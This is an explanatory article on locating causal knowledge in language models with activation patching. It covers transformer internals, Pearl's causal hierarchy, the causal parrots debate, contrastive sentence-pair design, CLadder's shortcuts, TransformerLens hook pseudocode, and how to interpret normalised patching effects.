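# Locating causal knowledge and causal reasoning in language models by caching and patching activations

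## What can be located when a language model handles cause and effect

A language model can continue "The road was icy, so the car" with "skidded" because it learned in training that ice makes cars skid, because "icy" and "skidded" appear together in many accident reports, or because "icy" followed by "so" usually leads to something bad. The output is the same in each case, so interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained neural networks, try to distinguish these explanations by looking inside the model. They record the numbers it produces while processing the sentence, called activations, then change some of them and measure the effect on the output. They want to find out whether the network contains causal information and, if so, where it is and what kind of information it is.

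### From a sentence to the next word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, had 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that later work adopted. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

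Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it gives each token so far a weight, gathers information from their residual streams in proportion, and adds the result at the current position. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at a single position without drawing on any other. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps of a layer as additions to the vector x at position i:

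x(i) ← x(i) + the summed outputs of the layer's attention heads, computed from positions 1 to i

x(i) ← x(i) + MLP(x(i))

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last token's position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Because every component works by adding to the vector, Ferrando and colleagues can also write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original token vector. We can therefore ask how much a single head added to the logit of "skidded".

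A language model predicts the next word from the final token position only. In "The road was icy, so the car", that position is "car", so information from "icy" can affect the prediction only if attention heads in some layer carry it to "car". An experimenter can look for this information at "icy" in the early layers, at "car" in the later layers, or in the heads that carry it. In this research, a location is a combination of layer, component and token position.

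### Three uses of the word "causal"

The word "causal" has three unrelated meanings in this literature, sometimes within a page. One applies to the text, where a causal relation is a cause-effect link between events that the text describes or presupposes, such as ice causing a skid.

The word "causal" can also describe the experimenter's method. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) explain that interpretability researchers generally call a method causal when it intervenes on part of the model or its inputs. To intervene on the model, researchers deliberately change an internal activation and see how the output changes. They can do this even with text that has nothing to do with causes, for example to find out how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

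The word "causal" can also describe a model's architecture. Left-to-right language modelling is "sometimes called causal" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Such a model has an attention mask that blocks each position from using later tokens. A "causal language model" in this sense may have no causal knowledge.

The attention mask prevents the activations at any word from depending on later words. The activations at "icy" are therefore the same whether the next word is "so" or "yet", and a trace of the connective, the word that signals how two clauses are related, can appear only at the connective or after it. In "The car skidded because the road was icy", the model processes the effect before the cause, so its activations at "skidded" cannot reflect the later statement that the road was icy.

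### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. An association question is how likely a car is to skid, given that the road is icy. An intervention question is whether fewer cars will skid if the council salts the road tonight. A counterfactual question is whether a car that skidded on the ice would have skidded had the road been dry. Answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that data from a lower level are almost never enough to answer a higher-level question. For example, accident records might show that skids are more common on days when people wear heavy coats, but they would not show whether banning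 coats would prevent skids.

Researchers apply these levels both to the events in a text and to the model itself. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply them to the model. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, gives evidence of association by showing that the information is present in a layer. Removing a component's contribution, or copying in an activation from another run (activation patching), gives evidence about an intervention by showing how that change affected the prompts tested. A counterfactual is what a particular prompt would have produced under a change that nobody made, and Joshi and colleagues consider claims of this kind largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They insist that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next, and they find that researchers often make that jump.

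### Four things a search might find

Suppose an experimenter changes an activation at the word "icy" and the model stops predicting "skidded". Something at that position affects the prediction, and it could be any of at least four things.

A stored causal fact is a cause-effect link that the model learned in training and can use when the prompt does not state it. For example, the prompt "The road was icy, so the car" does not state that ice causes skids. The definition does not depend on how the model acquired the link. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) suggests that a model may complete a sentence because it has learned the causal relation as a linguistic association. Such an association counts as a stored causal fact if it has a direction and still holds when the wording changes.

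The prompt may instead supply the causal relation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each problem in CLadder, a benchmark of about 10,000 problems, states which variable affects which and gives all the numbers needed. A model could therefore, in principle, solve a problem without already knowing how its variables are related.

A procedure for combining causal relations derives a new relation from several others, which can come from training or from the prompt. For example, if rain freezes overnight and ice reduces grip, then rain in the evening can cause a car to slide off the road the next morning. The same steps should work on any content.

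A surface pattern is a regularity in wording that lets a model reach the right answer without using the causal relation. Elhage and colleagues give a very simple example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which even a transformer with no layers can capture. The patterns in causal sentences are subtler and include words that occur together, clauses that match in sentiment, and connectives that call for agreement or contrast. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites research in which models relied on the order in which events appear. Whether a model uses a surface pattern or the underlying concept matters in practice. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses a request because of a concept of toxicity or a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. They expect the concept to generalise far more reliably.

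Changes to the prompt can separate the four candidates. An experimenter can change "so" to "yet", replace the events with others, ask whether the skid made the road icy, or add evidence that cars in this town grip better on ice. CLadder already includes versions of two of these changes. According to *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024), CLadder's "nonsensical" items use meaningless variables, and its "anti-commonsense" items give familiar concepts made-up causal relationships.

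| Candidate | "So" becomes "yet" | Other events | Direction reversed | Prompt gives contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored causal fact | The link remains available; the answer turns against it ("held the road") | Survives paraphrase ("frozen" for "icy"); no help with invented events | Ice causes skids and skids do not cause ice, whichever comes first in the text | Still favours "skidded" |
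| Relation read from the prompt | Changes if the connective was what stated the relation | Works for any events the prompt links, invented ones included | Follows the direction the prompt states | Follows the evidence |
| Procedure that combines relations | No change unless a link changes | Same steps for any content | Reversing one link breaks the chain | Changes only the conclusions that depend on the altered link |
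| Surface pattern | Co-occurrence: no change. Connective pattern: answer flips, even for unrelated events | Strength follows the frequency of the word pair or the sentiment of the clauses | Co-occurrence: no difference. Order pattern: the event mentioned first passes for the cause | Little change, unless the added words bring associations of their own |

No single column is enough to tell these explanations apart. A stored causal fact and a stored co-occurrence both keep "skidded" more likely in the town where ice grips, so contrary evidence cannot separate them. Reversing the direction separates them better, but not conclusively, because "ice caused the skid" is presumably more common than "the skid caused ice", and word frequency alone could produce the same result. A flip after "yet" is equally consistent with a model that applies its knowledge of ice and one that has only learned to follow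 a gloomy clause and "yet" with a cheerful clause.

A model can also appear to follow a reasoning procedure when it is relying on surface patterns. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) reports on a benchmark of more than 200,000 problems in which a model must infer causal relations from stated correlations. Seventeen models performed close to chance. Further training raised their scores, but only on problems that resembled the training set.

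More than one of the four may be at work in the same run. Jin describes a "competition of mechanisms", in which recall of a learned fact and copying from the prompt both influence the output, and the task is to trace where one of them dominates. An experiment on the icy road example could show that a stored fact and a co-occurrence each add to the logit of "skidded".

### The causal parrots argument

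Sceptics doubt that there is much causal reasoning to locate. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models talk about causality without being causal. Its opening example is the fact that air gets colder with altitude. A person can establish this by running a causal discovery algorithm on measurements from many cities and mountains, or can look it up in Wikipedia. The Wikipedia sentence is correct, but Zečević and colleagues hold that understanding means learning from the measurements, and a language model has only the sentence to learn from.

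Their two further reasons are that a language model contains no explicit causal assumptions, such as equations that specify what depends on what, and that observational data cannot settle questions about interventions without causal assumptions, as a theorem about Pearl's hierarchy shows.

Models nonetheless answer many such questions correctly, and the paper's main contribution is to explain how they could. Text is unusual observational data because it contains other people's causal conclusions. Zečević and colleagues formalise this with structural causal models, sets of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and some noise. They define a "meta" model as one whose observations are enough to answer intervention questions about another model. They use the example of the correlation (r = 0.791) between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates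 per ten million people, for which national wealth is a plausible common cause. Nobody could tell from the figures alone whether making people eat more chocolate would produce more laureates, but someone who reads that "wealth drives both" can work out that it would not. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer only where the training data contained that fact and repeating it served the training objective.

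A proof would have to identify the meta model behind the training text and show that answering with the causal facts minimises training error. The paper judges both steps infeasible, or nearly so, and tests only whether models answer with such facts. On twenty questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45 per cent, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) 50 and Meta's OPT 20. GPT-4 scored 100 per cent, but the paper warns that the questions may have been in the model's training data. Another fifteen questions used short causal chains with ordinary words or made-up ones such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-3 got none of the six wholly made-up items right, and GPT-4 got all six.

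That GPT-4 result is hard to explain as literal recitation, since no encyclopedia records what a quab causes. It does not refute the conjecture, because the schema "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z" is surely in the training text and a model could fill in the blanks. But the conjecture does not specify how abstract a recited fact can become before reciting it amounts to a procedure, so it is hard to name a result that would count against it.

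A model that recites "height lowers temperature" in any wording, and never the other way round, has a stored causal fact. Finding such a fact does not count against the parrots argument, which if anything predicts it. The argument is that the model could not reach a causal conclusion nobody had written down. No experiment on activations will settle the further dispute over whether learning from text can ever amount to understanding.

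Later papers have strengthened the sceptical case, mostly with the same methods. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes models' apparent successes to "level-1" reasoning, which draws on knowledge associated in the training corpus, and finds models weak at discovering new causal knowledge. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery* reports that performance dropped significantly on a benchmark built from news that the models had not seen in training. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) describes models that reconstructed the causal graphs of well-known benchmarks from the variable names alone, so high scores on those benchmarks are poor evidence of inference.

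Output accuracy alone cannot settle the question either way. High scores are ambiguous even in the parrots experiments. With a worked example in the prompt, Luminous rose to 75 per cent on the chain questions, the same score a program would get by always answering "yes". Zečević and colleagues note that such examples biased the model towards giving the same answer throughout. They also concede, in an appendix, that someone who saw only the output could not distinguish knowing causality from understanding it.

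Low scores are also ambiguous. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) lists among its limitations that it cannot determine whether models failed to learn causal patterns or learned them but could not recall or apply them. Psychologists face the same gap between performance and competence in people, but researchers can manipulate a language model's internal representations directly, as *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) observes. On anti-commonsense items from CLadder, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) recovers the causal direction that fits the prompt's evidence from a model's internal state, even though the model's yes-or-no answer fails to express it. A benchmark would have scored those items as failures. The recovered direction shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the answer depends on it requires intervening on the model.

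## Writing sentence pairs that isolate causal knowledge

### Patching traces a difference

Activation patching needs two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations (the source run), then runs it on the other (the base run) and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts towards the source run's answer, the activation carried information that affects the answer. Copying information that both prompts share changes nothing, so the method can find only the components that handle what differs between them, and a claim such as "layer 9 stores the fact about ice" is shorthand for a result about the particular sentence pairs tested.

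*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates components that track the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark and recall its location. A third pair, ending "in the city of" and "in the country of", locates components that select which attribute to recall. Patching cannot reveal components that do the same thing in both prompts. For example, if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching misses the components that make the answer a country.

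The words an experimenter changes can determine which components patching finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research on the same model, GPT-2 small, had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

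### Six contrasts

For causal sentences, experimenters have six main ways to make the two prompts differ.

| Contrast | Example pair | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the connective | "The road was icy, so the car" / "The road was icy, yet the car" | The relation that the sentence signals |
| Replace an event | "The road was icy, so the car" / "The road was dry, so the car" | The event, and everything the model associates with it |
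| Reverse cause and effect | "Can ice cause skids?" / "Can skids cause ice?" | The direction, with the same words |
| Negate the cause | "The road was now icy, so the car" / "The road was not icy, so the car" | Whether the cause occurred |
| State contrary evidence | "Here, tyres slip on ice. The road was icy, so the car" / "Here, tyres grip on ice. The road was icy, so the car" | What the prompt claims about ice |
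| Use invented words | "Zory causes gwet. Can zory cause gwet?" / "Gwet causes zory. Can zory cause gwet?" | The stated direction, with no learned facts to help |

Swapping the connective is better suited to finding where the model processes "so" or "yet" and combines it with the events than to finding a stored causal fact. Any stored knowledge about ice is equally available in both prompts, so patching cannot locate it. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) built *For What Reason?* around this contrast.

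Replacing an event tests the stored causal fact more directly, because "icy" and "dry" have different effects. Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*. They filled templates such as "John had to [ACTION] because he is going to the [LOCATION]" with thousands of combinations, then replaced a word to make the sentence nonsensical. Their aim was to find where GPT-2 small registers that a sandwich is for eating, not singing. But "sandwich" and "eat" often appear together in ordinary text, so a component that tracks only this co-occurrence would pass the test.

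Swapping the cause and the effect in a prompt controls for co-occurrence, because both prompts contain the same words. *Causal Tongue-Tie* pairs the question of whether one thing causes another with its reverse. If the question is whether ice causes skids, "ice" and "skids" trade places, so a patch at either position copies in a different word as well as a different role. Patching later, at the question mark, avoids this. The paper also describes pairs that swap "cause" for "prevent". These keep every other word in place, but patching will then also pick out any component that responds only to the verb.

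Negating the cause keeps the topic constant, but it also involves components that handle "not" in any sentence. The correct answer is less clear too, because a car can skid on a road that is not icy.

When the prompt gives contrary evidence, patching traces that evidence, because the learned fact is the same in both runs. The learned fact can be seen only indirectly, if the model continues to favour a skid after reading that tyres grip. Invented words remove the learned fact altogether. A component that responds as strongly to "zory" as to "ice" is not a store of facts about ice. It may not be reasoning either, because in the table's example a model could answer correctly by checking whether the two words come in the same order in the statement and the question.

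### Rules for a usable pair

Both prompts should have the same number of tokens. Patching usually copies an activation from one run into the same token position in the other, and one extra word early in a sentence could pair "so" with "the". Zhang and Nanda kept the lengths equal by replacing key tokens with similar ones. Bhattacharyya and Wein matched the number of words, but this doesn't guarantee equal token counts, because a tokenizer may keep a common word whole and split a rarer one into three. Their negated sentences are also longer; for example, "She breaks rules" becomes "She did not break rules". An experimenter can still patch at the connective and the last token, which both versions have, but cannot patch every position in turn. Adding a filler word to the affirmative sentence fixes this, as in "She did often break rules" and "She did not break rules".

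Each answer should be a single token because the usual measure, the logit difference, compares two tokens at one position. It is the model's score for one candidate answer minus its score for the other. If the tokenizer splits "skidded", "slid" may be a safer answer. Two answers that begin with the same token would always give a difference of zero.

Before patching, the experimenter should check that the model answers both prompts correctly. A model that gives the same answer to both may be ignoring the difference the experimenter hopes to trace. Bhattacharyya and Wein patched only the sentences that their models completed correctly. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts on which GPT-2 XL averaged 49.0 per cent accuracy. The logit difference can still shift on items the model fails, but it is harder to say what that shift explains. However, filtering out those items limits the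 results to sentences that the model could already handle.

The correct answers should be balanced, both overall and within each cue. Among the anti-commonsense items in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, "yes" is correct 47.5 per cent of the time, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about half. Solved examples in the prompt should be balanced in the same way. A sample prompt in Bhattacharyya and Wein opens with four solved sentences in which "so" always goes with "able" and "yet" with "unable". A model could learn that rule from the examples without using any causal knowledge.

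Some templates should be held back for testing, because a component may respond to the template itself, and putting new words in an old template would not reveal this. Lee and colleagues list ten templates for their analysis of syntax, but six have identical wording, so splitting the list by number could mean testing on a template already used. Paired prompts should also stay together. *Causal Tongue-Tie* trains and tests its probe on different portions of the data and keeps each prompt in the same portion as its reversed partner, so the probe never trains on a near-copy of a test item. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes between prompts when searching for components and a wide range of prompts when confirming them. They warn that even then, the result is not evidence about prompts outside that range.

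### The eight-cell design

Bhattacharyya and Wein's study shows how shortcuts enter a design and how to remove them. Their models fill the gap in sentences such as "Lena studied hard, yet she was ____ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". With verbs like "studied", the answer is always "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet", so a model could answer from the connective alone. To prevent this, the researchers added verbs with a negative sense ("She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team"), and then versions with "not". ChatGPT generated 130 samples for training probes, and the researchers checked another 30 by hand for testing.

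The full design crosses three factors with two values each, which gives eight cells. Each factor can be coded as +1 or −1:

- connective: "so" is +1, "yet" is −1
- verb: favourable is +1, unfavourable is −1
- negation: no "not" is +1, "not" is −1

Multiplying the three numbers gives the answer, +1 for "able" and −1 for "unable". The sentences below use "study" as the favourable verb and "panic" as the unfavourable one, with "indeed" as filler to keep the lengths equal. Each continues with "to pass the exam".

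| Sentence | Connective × verb × negation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| John did indeed study, so he was ____ | (+1)(+1)(+1) = +1 | able |
| John did indeed study, yet he was ____ | (−1)(+1)(+1) = −1 | unable |
| John did not study, so he was ____ | (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1 | unable |
| John did not study, yet he was ____ | (−1)(+1)(−1) = +1 | able |
| John did indeed panic, so he was ____ | (+1)(−1)(+1) = −1 | unable |
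| John did indeed panic, yet he was ____ | (−1)(−1)(+1) = +1 | able |
| John did not panic, so he was ____ | (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1 | able |
| John did not panic, yet he was ____ | (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1 | unable |

Suppose a model uses only the connective and the verb. The two cells with "so" and "study", one with "not" and one without, have opposite answers, but the model gives both the same answer, so it gets one right and one wrong. The same is true for any other two cues, because changing the third always flips the answer. The next table gives the best score that any rule can reach with the cues listed.

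| Cues used | Favourable verbs, no "not" (2 cells) | Both kinds of verb, no "not" (4 cells) | All 8 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "able") | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Connective | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Verb | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Not" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Connective and verb | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Connective and "not" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Verb and "not" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Connective and the clause's overall sentiment | 100% | 100% | 100% |

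These percentages are what a shortcut could achieve if each cell appeared equally often. A model's score in each cell shows whether it uses a shortcut. For example, a model that relied on the connective alone would be right in four cells and wrong in the other four.

The eight cells also provide pairs with the same answer, which can show what an activation carries. For example, "John did indeed study, so" (the source) and "John did indeed panic, yet" (the base) both have the answer "able". If the copied activation carries only the connective, the base run becomes equivalent to "John did indeed panic, so", and the model should switch to "unable". If the activation carries the finished answer, the output should stay at "able". A pair that differs only in the connective cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the output should shift towards the source run's answer either way.

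### Matching sentiment and changing relevance

The last row of the shortcut table is the design's main weakness. Multiplying the verb's value by the negation's value gives the sentiment of the clause, which is good for studying and not panicking, and bad for panicking and not studying. The correct word is "able" when a good clause is followed by "so" or a bad clause is followed by "yet", and "unable" otherwise. A model could use this rule to solve all eight cells without knowing that studying helps people pass exams. The rule would also give "able" for "John did indeed sing, so he was ____ to pass the exam". Bhattacharyya and Wein trained one probe for the sentiment of the verb and another for the sentiment of the clause, so they can at least distinguish these two cues.

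An activation at "so" may reflect that John did something helpful, but it cannot reflect that it helped with this exam, because "exam" comes after "so".

To test for the causal fact, the two prompts should match in sentiment and connective and differ only in what the cause can bring about. Simply replacing "study" with "sing" does not work well, because neither "able" nor "unable" is then clearly right. It is better to give each cause an effect of its own and put the effect at the end:

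- "Lena found her pen, so she began to" (answer: "write")
- "Lena found her book, so she began to" (answer: "read")

Both discoveries are mildly pleasant, so sentiment cannot choose between "write" and "read". Co-occurrence still can, since "pen" and "write" often appear together. A version with "and" helps to measure this: "Lena found her pen, and she began to". The sequence of events is just as plausible, but the sentence no longer states that one led to the other. Let LD be the logit of "write" minus the logit of "read". The experimenter calculates how much the change from "book" to "pen" raises LD in each version:

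effect with "so" = LD(pen, so) − LD(book, so)

effect with "and" = LD(pen, and) − LD(book, and)

If the effect is the same size with "so" as with "and", plausibility or word association is enough to explain the model's preference. If it is larger with "so", the causal connective contributes to it. Equal effects do not prove that the model lacks the causal fact, because readers often infer a cause from "and" as well ("she slipped and broke her wrist").

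Lee and colleagues wrote non-causal versions of their own sentences with "and", "while" and "but". Some are hard to use for patching because they differ in length from the originals. For example, "Alice went to [LOCATION] because she wanted to [VERB] [OBJECT]" loses two words when "because she wanted to" becomes "and she". "But" also signals a contrast, so it is not a neutral replacement.

Another approach is to choose two words that often appear near the word for the effect, only one of which names a possible cause, as in "Can clouds cause rain?" and "Can umbrellas cause rain?" The phrase "clouds cause rain" may still be more common in the training text, so an experimenter with access to that text, or to a similar corpus, should count how often each phrase occurs.

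### CLadder as ready-made material

Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so many researchers use CLadder instead. According to Jin, the benchmark's software starts with a causal graph of three or four yes-or-no variables, a type of question from one of Pearl's three levels, and a set of probabilities. It calculates the correct answer by the rules of causal inference, then uses templates to turn the graph, the numbers and a yes-or-no question into English, with sentences such as "The overall probability of recovery is 60%". The published set has 10,112 questions (3,160 on association, 3,160 on intervention and 3,792 on counterfactuals), which average 81 words, and exactly half the answers are "yes".

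The same formal problem can have commonsense, nonsense or anti-commonsense content. Commonsense items take their variables from textbooks and papers on causality, for example a drug, the patient's gender and recovery. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study in which pairs of models debate causal questions, gives "zory affects gwet" as an example from the nonsense items. For anti-commonsense items, the software replaces the effect with something unusual, such as ear shape, or the cause with something irrelevant, such as playing card games.

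The anti-commonsense items therefore contradict common sense less than their name suggests. *Causal Tongue-Tie* illustrates them with a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, which directly contradicts a learned fact. But according to Jin, the software replaces a variable rather than reversing a known link. An item that links card games to lung cancer contradicts only the belief that the two are unrelated. An experimenter who wants the prompt to conflict with a learned fact should check the items individually or write new ones. The three kinds of content also don't form ready-made pairs for patching, because an invented word may split into more tokens than the ordinary word it replaces.

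A more serious problem is that CLadder has surface patterns of its own. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the original software. They could answer many questions about whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question used the word "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87 per cent accuracy from superficial features of the text. Deleting the causal graph and the background lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by at most 4.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the software supplies the numbers the correct formula needs, so a model can partly infer the calculation from which numbers are given. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that ranked CLadder among the benchmarks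 least prone to such shortcuts, so other benchmarks may be no safer.

For patching, this means that two CLadder questions with different numbers may lead only to the components that compare numbers. A better pair would keep every number and change only the causal graph. Suppose that zory occurs in half of all cases, and that both zory and gwet affect qixy. Gwet occurs in 20 per cent of cases with zory and 80 per cent of cases without it. The prompt also gives the probability of qixy:

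| | With gwet | Without gwet |
|---|---|---|
| With zory | 90% | 40% |
| Without zory | 80% | 30% |

The question is whether zory makes qixy more likely. If the prompt states that gwet affects zory, then gwet is a common cause of zory and qixy, and the right comparison is between cases with the same gwet status. Zory raises the chance of qixy by 10 points in both columns, so the answer is "yes". If the prompt states that zory affects gwet, then zory's effect on qixy includes the effect of making gwet less common. The overall chance of qixy is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 per cent with zory and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 per cent without it, so the answer is "no".

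The two prompts are identical except that one contains "gwet affects zory" and the other contains "zory affects gwet". A model that only compares the first two numbers would give the same answer to both, so the check for correct behaviour would exclude it before patching began.

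## Caching activations and patching them into another run

Once a sentence pair is ready, the experimenter needs one run of each prompt and then a further run for every activation tested. Take "Lena found her pen, so she began to" as the source prompt and "Lena found her book, so she began to" as the base prompt. The logit difference is again "write" minus "read". The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, save its activations in a cache indexed by layer, component and token position, and record the logit difference.
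2. Run the model on the base prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the base prompt again, but at one chosen place replace the activation with its counterpart from the cache. The model then computes everything after that place from the replacement.
4. Record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer, position and component of interest.

The replacement uses a hook, a function that runs when the model reaches a named point in its computation and can read or overwrite the numbers there. The pseudocode below follows *The Hook System*, from the documentation of TransformerLens, a Python library for this kind of work. It patches the residual stream at the start of each layer, one position at a time.

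```python
source = "Lena found her pen, so she began to"
base   = "Lena found her book, so she began to"

def logit_diff(logits):                  # scores at the last token
    return logits[0, -1, WRITE] - logits[0, -1, READ]

source_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(source)
ld_source = logit_diff(source_logits)
ld_base   = logit_diff(model(base))

for layer in range(n_layers):
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.hook_in"     # residual stream entering the layer
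    for pos in range(n_tokens):
        def patch(activation, hook):
            activation[:, pos, :] = cache[name][:, pos, :]
            return activation
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(base, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
        effect[layer, pos] = (logit_diff(logits) - ld_base) / (ld_source - ld_base)
```

Older code calls the same point "hook_resid_pre", and TransformerLens still accepts that name. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a version that wraps each model's original code instead of reimplementing it, as earlier versions did, and covers 48 architectures. Version 3 also leaves the model's weights unchanged, while earlier versions adjusted them by default. One of those adjustments shifted all the logits by the same amount, so a single token's logit may differ from that in an older study, though logit differences are unaffected.

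The other main library, nnsight, lets the experimenter read and overwrite activations with ordinary Python statements, without registering hooks. It can also send the same code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs experiments on large models it has already loaded.

### The normalised effect

The last line of the pseudocode puts the result on a common scale:

effect = (patched − base) / (source − base)

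Each term is a logit difference. If the source run gives 3.0, the base run −1.0 and the patched run 1.0, the effect is (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5. The patch therefore moved the logit difference halfway from its value for "book" to its value for "pen".

In this example the model favours "write" by 3 after "pen" but favours "read" by only 1 after "book". It therefore leans towards "write" by 1 whatever Lena found, perhaps because "write" is the more likely word after "began to". This lean is present in all three runs, so the formula cancels it. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda found a similar lean in GPT-2 small, where a fixed bias favoured "John" over "Mary" by about 1 in a total logit difference of 3.

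The effect can fall below 0. If the patched run gave −2.0, the effect would be −0.25, so the activation from the "pen" run would have pushed the model further towards "read". Some attention heads consistently work against the right answer. The effect can also exceed 1. If the patched run gave 4.0, it would be 1.25. This may happen when the patch brings in a component that pushes the model towards "write", while the components that would have counteracted it keep their values from the base run. A total near 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a group of components can appear to account for all of a behaviour because it contains half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones.

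If the source and base runs give almost the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and a small change looks very large. Averaging the logit differences over all pairs before dividing reduces this problem.

### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers usually call the prompt that shows the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other prompt "corrupted". They can copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, or copy in the opposite direction to test whether the clean activation being replaced is necessary for it.

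The two directions can give different answers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Corrupting the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Restoring the neuron brings the answer back, but restoring the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. The pattern reverses when two components do the same job and either is enough. Restoring one of them then works, and corrupting one of them changes nothing. (Some models also repair themselves, with other components taking over from a damaged one.)

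Restoring the neuron works because its saved activation already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Any late activation likewise reflects earlier computation. If copying a single activation from layer 10 turns "read" into "write", the model may have computed the connection between pens and writing much earlier, and layer 10 may only be passing on the result.

With "pen" and "book", either prompt can be the clean one. Nanda warns that such symmetrical pairs can be misleading. If the two logit differences are −2 and 2, a patch that wipes out the logits gives a difference of 0 and an effect of 0.5. In the example above, with −1 and 3, the same patch would have an effect of 0.25. The experimenter can detect this problem by looking at the two logits separately, because a patch that carries "pen" should raise "write" as well as lower "read".

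### Word replacement or noise, logit difference or probability

An experimenter can also corrupt a prompt without writing a second sentence. In their causal tracing of facts, Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the initial vectors of the key words, then restored activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the key words with similar ones and found that the two methods often gave different results.

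In an experiment on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL were restored at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompt had been corrupted with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable when it had been corrupted by replacing words. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

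Word replacement and noise also identified different heads in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. When Zhang and Nanda measured the effect by probability, word replacement identified three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, but neither of the two heads that detect the repetition. Noise identified two of the four steering heads and one of the two repetition-detecting heads.

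Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name to the output put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the steering heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 under word replacement. Noise also made a head that normally helps with the task look harmful.

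This evidence is tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a larger model, word replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement whenever a similar word of the same token length is available. Another reason to prefer it for causal sentences is that noise on "pen" can remove all information about what Lena found, including that it was an object, and a restored activation might be supplying any of that information. Replacing "pen" with "book" removes only the information that distinguishes the two.

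The choice of measure also affects how important a component seems. Probability is easier to understand than a logit difference, but the same change in the logit difference can shift the probability by very different amounts. If "write" and "read" were the only possible words, a rise in the logit difference from −1 to 1 would take the probability of "write" from 27 to 73 per cent, while a rise from 4 to 6 would add less than 2 percentage points. Measured by probability, a component that always adds the same amount to a logit could therefore seem important in one sentence and irrelevant in another.

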